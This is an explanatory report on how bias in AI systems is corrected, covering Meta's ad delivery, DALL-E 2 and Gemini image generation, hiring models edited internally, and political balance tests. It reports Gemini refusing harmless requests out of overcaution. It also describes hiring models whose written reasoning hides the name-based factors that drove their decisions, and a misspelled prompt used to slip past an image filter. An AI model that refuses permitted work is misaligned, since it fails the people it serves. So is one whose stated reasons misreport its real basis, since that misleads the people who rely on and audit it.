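The system also does not control its baseline. The voter lists in the study were half Black, but Meta matched fewer Black voters to accounts, so the matched audience was about 43% Black. The system then delivered about 42% of impressions to Black users, reproducing its baseline almost exactly, including the imbalance from matching.

### Checking the output without opening the model

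The case for regulating the output is that outsiders can check it. To verify that Meta had removed gender associations from its click model, they would need access to the model and an agreed test for when the associations were gone. Checking coverage requires only counts, and Guidehouse recalculated it from totals for each ad. Imana and colleagues, working as ordinary advertisers, confirmed the fall in variance by running 36 pairs of ads for at most $1,440.

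The official check was limited. Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in the published tables, but both were calculated from totals Meta supplied, so the match confirms only the arithmetic, not the counts. Guidehouse also tested some earlier steps by running invented users through Meta's sampling and race estimation. It placed no ads of its own, and Imana and colleagues note that it received no information about costs, so it could not have detected the price increase they found.

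Coverage also counts every ad above the minimum size equally, regardless of how many impressions it gets. The 81% race target for ads with more than 1,000 impressions would let Meta leave the largest 19% uncorrected. Using about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. They did not find that Meta had left these ads uncorrected, but the published coverage figures could not show whether it had.

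Most of these gaps have remedies that also rely on outputs. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead of impressions, setting separate targets for small and large campaigns, and addressing leveling down explicitly. A regulator could check all of this without seeing the model, but none of it would change how Meta delivers a university's ad.

### The end of the settlement's term

The settlement's four-year term and the court's oversight were due to end on June 27, 2026. Meta's duties to run the system and report on it applied only during the term, as did the government's promise not to bring another Fair Housing Act case over the same allegations. The Act still applies to Meta's housing ads.

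It is unclear whether Meta kept the system running. Austin's announcement has no update after December 2023. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the latest covering the period to August 2024. If Meta has continued voluntarily, housing ads now have a correction but no enforceable target, as job and credit ads did when Imana and colleagues tested them.

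## Image generators told to show diverse people

Meta corrected its ad delivery only at the output. OpenAI tried both kinds of correction on DALL-E 2, an image generator it began previewing in April 2022. It reweighted the training data and later began altering users' requests. Google's 2024 attempt to make its Gemini app show diverse people is the best-known case of overcorrection.

### Reweighting DALL-E 2's training data

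OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a side effect of filtering violent and sexual pictures out of DALL-E 2's training data. To test the filter, the company trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the request "a ceo", the first copy generated more pictures of men than women, and the second generated almost only men.

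OpenAI suggested two causes for the skew: the original pictures may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often, and the filtering classifiers may have been biased themselves. OpenAI had also accepted many false alarms in order to catch nearly everything harmful. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures broke no rule. Counts of caption words confirmed the skew, as filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

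The remedy was to give more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filter had thinned out. In OpenAI's example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. Counting each dog twice during training restores the balance. Real pictures don't divide so neatly, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. If p is the probability it gives to "unfiltered", then

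weight = p / (1 − p)

A picture with p = 0.8 is four times as likely to come from the unfiltered data as from the filtered data, so it gets a weight of 4. For the cats and dogs, p would be about 0.43 and 0.6, giving weights of 0.75 and 1.5, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak because a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories the filter affected.

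The weights reduced the drop in "woman" from 14% to about 1% and turned a 6% drop in "man" into a gain of about 1%. After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples where filtering had worsened the skew.

The reweighting was meant to do only that. The unfiltered model already drew mostly male executives, and OpenAI treated bias in the original data as a separate, harder problem. Reweighting also can't restore the pictures the filter removed; it can only make the remaining ones count for more. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI made the filters for its next generator less selective, which enlarged the training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

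### Adding words to users' requests

In July 2022, OpenAI added a second correction, this time outside the model. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that OpenAI applies "at the system level" when a request mentions a person, such as a "firefighter", without giving a race or gender.

The announcement did not explain the mechanism, but users soon found evidence of it. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says", with nothing after it. DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". Apparently, the system had added the word to the end of the request and the model had treated it as the text of the sign. A spokesperson told the magazine that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" requests, with odds based on the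 world's population.

OpenAI's evidence that this worked was an internal evaluation in which users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement gave no starting figure, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also gave no results for requests where added variety would be a mistake. Readers can't compare the 12-fold rise with the effect of the reweighting, because OpenAI measured that effect by counting caption words.

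Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the technique a "sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased. The technique did leave the model unchanged, but it also acted on the skew in the original data, which the reweighting was designed to preserve.

### What Gemini drew and what Google confirmed

Google's chatbot app, Gemini, began generating pictures of people in early February 2024. On February 21, a user posted pictures it had made from the prompt "a 1943 German Solidier", misspelled on purpose to get past a filter that blocked Nazi images. According to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*, the pictures appeared to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniforms.

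Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* describes tests in which Gemini made similar errors, showing people of color as America's founding fathers and as popes through the ages. When reporters asked for historically accurate popes, Gemini refused. Users also found that it would make a "glamour shot" of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but not of a white one. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported on February 22 that Google had paused the feature after critics, including Elon Musk, called it "woke". US procurement rules against "woke AI" later addressed the same complaint.

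In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave the company's account of two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become more cautious over time than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it misclassified as sensitive. The refusal to show white couples looks like an example of this caution. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* had already judged it a bug, not a policy, and Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group.

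Raghavan also confirmed that the feature used Google's Imagen 2 image model, but he did not say that Gemini rewrote users' requests. That claim comes from reporters. In an article in the AI Incident Database, Ars Technica inferred that Gemini added terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to requests before passing them to the image model, partly from an X user's claim to have persuaded Gemini to describe the process. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* gave a similar account and noted that Google had not confirmed it.

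The inference is plausible, since OpenAI had done the same thing two years earlier. If it is right, Gemini's rule was an output constraint. But "tuned" can also mean further training, in which case Google would have taught the model itself to show diverse people without teaching it when not to.

### Whether a conditional rule would have been enough

Whatever the mechanism, Gemini treated requests that already determined who should appear as if they left the choice open. The obvious fix is to add variety only when a request doesn't specify race or gender, as OpenAI had described its own technique. The table shows the results if a program decides this by searching the request for words that name a race or gender.

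| Request | What determines who should appear | What the conditional rule does |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse | Nothing | Adds variety, as intended |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | The wording | Leaves race alone, as intended |
| A German soldier in 1943 | The historical setting | Adds variety, wrongly |

The last request names no race or gender, so the rule still applies. A developer could list exceptions, such as dates, wars and offices, but no list would be complete, and a misspelling had already gotten past one of Gemini's filters. The exceptions could also be wrong. Turning off variety for every soldier of 1943 would produce all-white Allied armies, although hundreds of thousands of Indian and African soldiers fought in them.

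Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested what it takes to get such cases right. They compiled 756 groups of participants in historical events and looked up which races or genders each group included. They asked DALL-E 3 to draw each group, with and without a diversity instruction. The score is the share of seven racial categories, or two genders, that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. For example, a picture of the founding fathers with one Black man among the white men would get six of the seven racial categories right. The table gives results for one of their two diversity instructions, which told the model that people of any gender, skin color or race could have taken part.

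| Request | Race score | Gender score |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Same, after step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 71.8% |
| Same, with facts recalled by a language model | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| Same, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 79.3% |

In the third row, a language model reasoned about the request before DALL-E 3 drew it. This recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost on race but only a quarter of that lost on gender. Wan and colleagues found that the language model could correctly work out that only men had taken part and still plan ways to include women, because it had been instructed to show diversity. Adding retrieved facts raised accuracy on both race and gender above the levels for requests with no diversity instruction, though nearly a third of the racial categories were still wrong. Some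 of those errors may come from the software that labeled the faces.

A conditional rule could therefore have prevented Gemini's historical errors, but the condition would have to depend on the facts behind a request, not its wording. A system applying the rule would have to find those facts and let them override the instruction to show diverse people, which amounts to judging when variety is appropriate.

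*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) gives part of this judgment to a language model. For each request, the model proposes target shares for groups, with sources and an estimate of its confidence. The user chooses equal shares, real-world statistics or some other goal, and the system writes separate prompts for each group in those proportions. An auditor can then compare the pictures with a declared target, which was impossible with Gemini.

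### Newer image models

An image generator can show more varied people without becoming less historically accurate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL-E 3 with its successor, an image generator built into the GPT-4o language model. The last row of the table covers requests such as "the founding fathers", for which OpenAI expects no variety.

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
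|---|---|---|
| Men, in pictures of one person | 86% | 79% |
| White people, in pictures of one person | 90% | 67% |
| Pictures that match the expected group | 92% | 97% |

The addendum does not identify what caused the improvement. GPT-4o still had a strong skew. For 54% of requests for one person, all 20 attempts produced the same gender. OpenAI planned to address this by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training. It's hard to tell whether that worked, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for a much newer model, reports tests for sexual, violent and other prohibited content but no figures on gender, race or historical accuracy.

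An outside audit from early 2026 found that commercial models were still far from balanced. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures from four phrases, such as "a person" and "someone". Software classified 93.7% of the people from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as women and 70.6% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men. About 96% of the people from each model were white. Small changes in wording greatly affected OpenAI's model, which drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but 27.5% for "someone".

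Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male skew in its training data. The audit can't confirm this, and the software found no Black people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, which doesn't fit a general push for diversity. Balestri also used the developer interfaces, so the audit would have missed any correction that the companies apply only in their consumer apps.

Asking for diversity still has unpredictable effects. In a small test by Raza and colleagues, a diversity instruction changed the chief executives in Imagen 4.0's images from all white to 89% Asian and 11% Black. The same kind of instruction barely changed the nurses in FLUX.1-dev's images, who went from 90% to 83% white and were all women with or without it.

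### Fine-tuning and internal edits under harder tests

Corrections inside the model are more consistent, but they also weaken on unfamiliar requests. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model. One was the original. The second had a text encoder, the part that turns a request into numbers, fine-tuned to reduce bias. The third used DiffLens, a method that edits the model's representations as it generates an image.

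To find harder requests, the researchers had a language model write natural descriptions that did not mention gender. At each word, a classifier used the image generator's internal activity to estimate how male the resulting pictures would be, and the search favored continuations that raised the estimate. The researchers discarded any requests that revealed the gender. The table shows the average share of men in the pictures.

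| Requests | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Written by a language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Searched for a male skew | 91% | 76% | 67% |

On the requests written by people, fine-tuning seems to have corrected a skew that was already small. But those figures are averages, so opposite skews in different occupations can cancel out. The edit overcorrected on the same requests, producing 69% women. On the searched requests, both corrections reduced the share of men, but men were still a large majority. The search looks for bad cases, so a typical user would not see 76%. Still, quite ordinary wording can trigger a skew. For example, adding "with intense focus" to a request for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

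Editing only the text encoder may be part of the problem, because changes to the request or its encoding can miss bias that arises while the picture is forming. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied two newer generators, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, by copying the output of one layer at a time from one run into another. It found that a small number of layers had most of the influence on stereotyped features and reinforced the stereotypes as the picture formed. Its method adjusts those layers directly.

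*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) applies a conditional rule to the model's internal activity. Before the image is generated, it measures how strongly the request activates the direction for "male" or "female". If either signal is above a threshold, as it usually is for "a male doctor", it changes nothing. Otherwise, it removes the existing gender signal and adds a randomly chosen one, at the strength typical of requests that name a gender. Across four generators, this reduced the average gap from equal shares by up to 87%.

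The threshold lies halfway between the average signal for requests that name the attribute and the average for those that don't. A request such as "a German soldier in 1943" names neither race nor gender, so the method will leave it alone only if the setting pushes the signal above the threshold. Lowering the threshold would leave more of these requests alone, but it could also exempt the strongest stereotypes from correction, because they too produce a strong signal for one gender without naming it.

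## Hiring decisions: anti-bias instructions and edits inside the model

Corrections to image generators are hard to compare because different teams tested them on different pictures. For hiring, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried both approaches on the same résumés in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They tested an output constraint, which was an instruction telling a language model not to discriminate, and an edit to the model's representations of race and gender.

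### Identical résumés with different names

Karvonen and Marks made copies of about 120 real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the names and pronouns to vary the applicant's apparent race and gender. A model read one copy at a time and decided whether to interview the applicant. Since the qualifications were identical, any gap in interview rates between groups had to come from the names and pronouns.

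Each request included one of four anti-bias instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- an emphatic warning that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, either against historically disadvantaged groups or in their favor
- a request to double-check for hidden assumptions
- a long statement on fair hiring, which warns that a language model may consistently favor one group even with good intentions

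The instructions seemed to work in the simple setting, where the request contained little else. Averaged over the four instructions, the racial gap was below 2 percentage points in each of the four open models. Earlier studies had reached the same conclusion with similarly simple requests.

The realistic setting added details that an employer might include. One version named Meta as the company, listed job locations and included text about company culture from Meta's careers page. Others named General Motors or Palantir, and some added that the company had more than 200 applicants and wanted only the top 10%. With the same instructions, gaps of up to 12 points appeared in favor of Black and female applicants.

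No instruction was reliable across models. With Meta's details, the legal reminder left a racial gap of 1 point in OpenAI's GPT-4o but 14 points in Mistral Small 24B, an open model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still favored Black applicants by 11 points under the long statement, which warns against this fault. Small changes to the task also affected the gap. Gemini's average gap was about 8 points when it answered only yes or no, roughly zero when it had to give its reasoning first, and about 7 points when the request also included the top-10% rule.

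Karvonen and Marks tested whether the passages praising diversity in Meta's culture page had tilted the decisions. When they deleted them, the gaps stayed about the same size.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. Where the decisions showed a significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also checked 63 résumés for which Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. It accepted one of them under the name "Tamika Williams", citing transferable skills from government work, and rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker", partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

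*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) later tested seven models on résumés from the same study, and some of them did cite race or gender in their reasoning. The paper's count of these citations includes statements that race was "not a factor", however, so a citation is not always an admission that race or gender influenced the decision.

### How affine concept editing works

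Karvonen and Marks's second correction, affine concept editing, changes the numbers a model computes as it reads. At each layer, a language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Like Embedding Arithmetic for image generators, the method treats race as one direction among these numbers. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people from two groups, such as Black and White applicants, and average the activations for each group.
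2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, then rescale the list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. As the model reads a résumé, move each activation to b along u, and leave everything else about it unchanged.

If v is the original activation, its component along u is v·u, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The edited activation is

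v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary equally. The average is (6, 8) for White applicants and (3, 4) for Black applicants. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 10 and 5 along u, and their midpoint, b, is 7.5.

Suppose two copies of a résumé, one with each kind of name, produce the activations (10, 5) and (7, 1). These also lie at 10 and 5 along u. The edit subtracts 2.5u from the first and adds 2.5u to the second, so both become (8.5, 3). From here on, the model has no basis for treating the copies differently. Real copies may also differ in other directions, and the edit would not remove those differences.

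A simpler edit would set the component along u to zero. This would also make the two copies identical, but at (4, −3), much further from the original activations. In early trials, this edit damaged Google's Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers, so Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint.

They applied the edit at every layer and to every word, for race and gender together.

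### How well the edit worked

The table shows the average racial gap over the four instructions, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favored Black applicants. The last column gives the change in the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Simple setting | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and the edit | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
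| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The edit brought the average gap below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. Every edited run also included one of the instructions, so the comparison is between instructions alone and instructions with the edit.

The edit also reduced bias when résumés signaled race through colleges instead of names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly White ones, Georgetown and Emory. The unedited Gemma-3 12B favored applicants from the Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. With the edit, it favored those from the other two by about 2 points. The researchers had not used colleges to find the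 race direction, so this is good evidence that the edit generalizes.

Some individual gaps are larger than the averages. With the edit and the hidden-assumptions instruction, Gemma-3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points. With the long statement, it favored men by 3.2 points, and the two gaps partly cancel in the average. Each rate is based on only about 220 decisions, so some of these gaps may be noise.

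The edit also changed how many applicants the models recommended for interviews. With Meta's details in the prompt, Gemma-3 12B originally recommended 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants. After the edit, it recommended 67% of all applicants, more than it had for either group. Mistral's overall rate fell from 40% to 33%, slightly below its earlier rate for White applicants. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias, but closing a gap would normally leave the overall rate between the two groups' old rates. The edit must have affected something besides race and gender, and an employer using these models would notice the change in how many applicants they recommended.

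The method requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks tested it only on open models. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were tested only with the anti-bias instructions. The tests also covered only two races and two genders, and the requests had no detailed job descriptions.

A small gap also doesn't show that the model can no longer distinguish candidates by race or gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports results for a different edit, which adds a gender direction to the activations of Llama-2-7B, an older open model. After this edit, the model preferred words of the intended gender in 92.6% of cases, but a new classifier could recover the original gender from the edited activations with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. Affine concept editing may leave less of this information in the activations, since it moves both groups to the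 same point. Karvonen and Marks's stated aim was to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, not necessarily to erase every trace of them.

### Race representations that depended on the format

Two months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, got weaker results from a similar idea. They used two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, and made up short profiles of college and job applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. Gemma admitted 62% of the White college applicants and 50% of the Black ones.

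Their measure, BiasScore, is how much decisions vary between equally qualified applicants from the four groups. It runs from 0, when the name never affects the decision, to 50. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. Several other instructions brought the score to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a related "Illusion of Neutrality", in which a résumé screener looks unbiased because it is bad at the task.

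To correct the model internally, Nguyen and Tan looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that together encode race. They copied part of one applicant's activation into another's and searched for the part that changed the decision as if the applicants had swapped names. The best subspace for admissions gave the expected decision up to 85% of the time. They then replaced its contents with the average over applicants of all races, which cut Gemma's BiasScore by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring.

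The subspace found on college applicants also worked on job applicants, reducing the score by 63%. But it failed when Nguyen and Tan presented the college profiles as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, and Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the correction reduced the bias, but barely more than replacing the layer's entire representation with an average did.

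Several differences between the two studies could explain why one edit generalized and the other did not:

- **What the method looked for.** Nguyen and Tan chose their subspace by its effect on decisions in one format, so it may have captured features of that format as well as race. Karvonen and Marks compared averages over many scenarios and never used the hiring decisions.
- **How much it changed, and where.** The race subspace had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in one of Gemma's layers, and the edit changed only the last word of the request, just before the answer. Affine concept editing changes one direction per attribute, but at every layer and word.
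- **The models.** Gemma 2B is less than a tenth the size of most of the models that Karvonen and Marks edited. Larger models may represent race more consistently.
- **The measure.** BiasScore counts every decision that changes with the name. An average gap allows changes in opposite directions to cancel, so a model could have no gap and still treat many individuals differently.

No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. The second seems the most likely reason for the collapse on bulleted lists, because removing 500 random dimensions also made Gemma reject everyone in the original format. Because the measures differ, a 57% reduction in BiasScore can't be compared directly with a gap below 1 point.

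### Rebalanced data and biased labels

Changing the training data can also mask a skew. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an audit study, in which researchers had sent employers about 40,000 fictitious résumés and recorded the replies. The jobs were in sales, office administration, cleaning and security. Applicants around age 30 got callbacks 19% of the time, versus 14% for comparable applicants around 50 or 65.

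Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict these callbacks, as a firm might to automate its past decisions. They then tried a common upstream correction, randomly deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. To measure fairness, they compared false positive rates between the age groups, where a false positive is an applicant the model selected who had not earned a callback. A higher rate among younger applicants means the model gives them more undeserved chances.

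On ordinary test data, the correction seemed to work and even to go slightly too far. One model, a random forest, had a false positive rate 3.1 points lower for younger applicants. However, the test labels came from the same employers, who had discriminated by age. Suppose an employer called back a 30-year-old only because of her age. A model that also selects her matches the label, so she is not counted as a false positive.

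Sariola and colleagues therefore repaired the labels. For each résumé, they estimated how much more likely a callback would be if the applicant were younger, then reversed the decisions that age had probably influenced most, until the two groups had equal callback rates. Equal rates were justified because the audit had given both groups comparable qualifications. Using the repaired labels reversed the apparent bias in favor of older workers. The same random forest's false positive rate was now 4.2 points higher for younger applicants, and a neural network's was 9.5 points higher.

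Training on repaired labels as well reduced the random forest's gap from 4.2 points to 1.7, with a small loss of accuracy. The test favors this method because the same procedure produced the training and test labels, and nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback. Rebalancing has a clearer problem, since it equalized the number of callbacks in each group but kept the employers' biased choices about who received them.

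### Correcting a model without retraining it

Cotta and Maddison (2025), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, argue that users who cannot retrain a model need test-time methods, which work on a finished model as it runs. They also argue that simply instructing a model to be fair is a poor method, since it relies on the model's interpretation of "fair".

Their alternative, out-of-context prompting, makes the user name the attribute that should not matter. To judge a biography without regard to gender, for example, the model would:

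1. rewrite the biography to remove signs of the person's gender
2. add a randomly chosen gender to the rewritten text
3. make its prediction from the new text
4. usually repeat the process three times and take the majority answer

The random choice breaks the link between the person's actual gender and the prediction, as long as the rewriting removes every clue to gender. Cotta and Maddison tested this on tasks such as identifying nurses and surgeons from biographies and recognizing toxic comments. On some tasks, their goal resembled equalized odds. Their method reduced bias in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model, compared with 14 for the best plain instruction. On average, their accuracy measure fell by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

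The method requires several extra model calls for each decision, and it changes the evidence given to the model. On a résumé, a careless rewrite could remove a qualification along with a clue to gender. Cotta and Maddison did not test résumé screening, and all the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

Deleting names takes less work than editing the model. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked five models to score 60 Japanese-style résumés under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a 10-point scale. An instruction to ignore the name and gender made no meaningful difference overall, but deleting the name removed nearly the whole effect. However, GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder. Deleting names also leaves other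 clues in place, such as the colleges in Karvonen and Marks's test.

### Where the lean came from, and newer models

In both hiring studies, the models favored groups that employers have often disfavored. One explanation is that earlier anti-bias training went too far. If so, Karvonen and Marks's edit is a second correction to offset the first, and the developer would do better to change the training, perhaps by steering the model's representations while it learns.

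*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favored White applicants by 2.1 points. Every model from 2024 or later either had no significant gap or favored Black applicants, by up to 3 points. Models that favored Black applicants also tended to favor women, which would make sense if the same training produced both preferences.

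But newer models also differ from GPT-3.5 in their data and size, and Gao and colleagues did not compare any model before and after its anti-bias training. The reversal is also not universal, since Gemma 2B, a 2024 model that Nguyen and Tan tested, favored White applicants. The models that do show the reversal could instead have learned it from what people write about hiring at large companies. Deleting Meta's diversity statements does not rule this out, because the company's name remained.

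Evidence on whether the problem persists is mixed. Arcuschin and colleagues gave models job descriptions along with the résumés, which the original tests did not do. Models including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast favored Black or female applicants by about 3 to 5 points in many of the tests where their reasoning rarely cited race or gender. Gao and colleagues found no significant gap in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. Their requests gave the company, job title and location but no culture text or top-10% rule, which made them closer to the simple setting where older models had also looked fair.

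*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) is more reassuring because it tested conditions meant to provoke bias. It audited three current models using weaker candidates, looser instructions and added language about cultural fit. The gaps by race and gender stayed very small, although the one open model reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status. The models could also tell stronger candidates from weaker ones, so the small gaps were not due to an inability to judge candidates. Newer training may have reduced the bias found in 2025, or these requests may have lacked whatever triggered it. These audits did not edit the models, so the evidence for affine concept editing in hiring still comes from four open models released by early 2025.

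## Political balance in chatbots

A rule on a chatbot's answers can directly make it treat both sides fairly on topics such as abortion or taxes, even if the model would still favor one side when forced to choose. The user sees only the answer and makes the decision, whereas a hiring model makes a decision about each applicant, so its judgment matters as well as its wording. A rule on a chatbot's answers masks a problem only if the model still favors one side in answers that the rule doesn't cover, such as very short replies or long arguments with a persistent user.

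### Anthropic's instructions and character training

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes two methods for making the company's Claude models even-handed. The first is a system prompt that tells Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and give the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Anthropic says the system prompt can make a substantial difference but is "not a foolproof method", because Claude may still give answers that don't follow it. The prompt also applies only to Anthropic's own chat service. Businesses that build on Claude through its programming interface don't get these instructions and can configure the model to reflect their own views.

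The second method, character training, uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for responses that more closely match a set of written traits. One trait is to try to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints.

Character training is an upstream correction because it changes the reward, and its effects remain when a business removes the system prompt. But many of the traits describe the model's answers, so a model that perfectly hid a political lean would earn the full reward. Anthropic calls the process experimental and reports no scores for a model trained without it, so outsiders cannot tell how much it contributes. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes training as building in the behavior and the system prompt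 as reinforcing it.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's paired-prompts test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as persuasive essays for Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The 2025 version had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both requests get equally deep, engaged and well-supported help
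- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a response acknowledges the other side
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help

Even-handedness scores in November 2025 were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of responses. Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

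Using a Claude model to grade Claude models is a concern, so Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5 as the grader. The two models' grades for even-handedness agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response merely noted that the issue was complex, while Claude marked the pair down. Anthropic also tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their companies' system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, which may explain part of GPT-5's lower score.

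OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses single requests instead of pairs. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

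OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on political bias than their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. It did not say which change in training or instructions reduced the bias. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased answers more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, a rate of 0.01% overall would mean that 10% of the political responses were biased.

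### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, the Washington Post reported a much less favorable result. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put more than two dozen policy questions to six models through their programming interfaces. A system prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

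The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the other 93%. Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", gave left-only answers half the time. Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as "anti-woke", gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave left-leaning ones more often.

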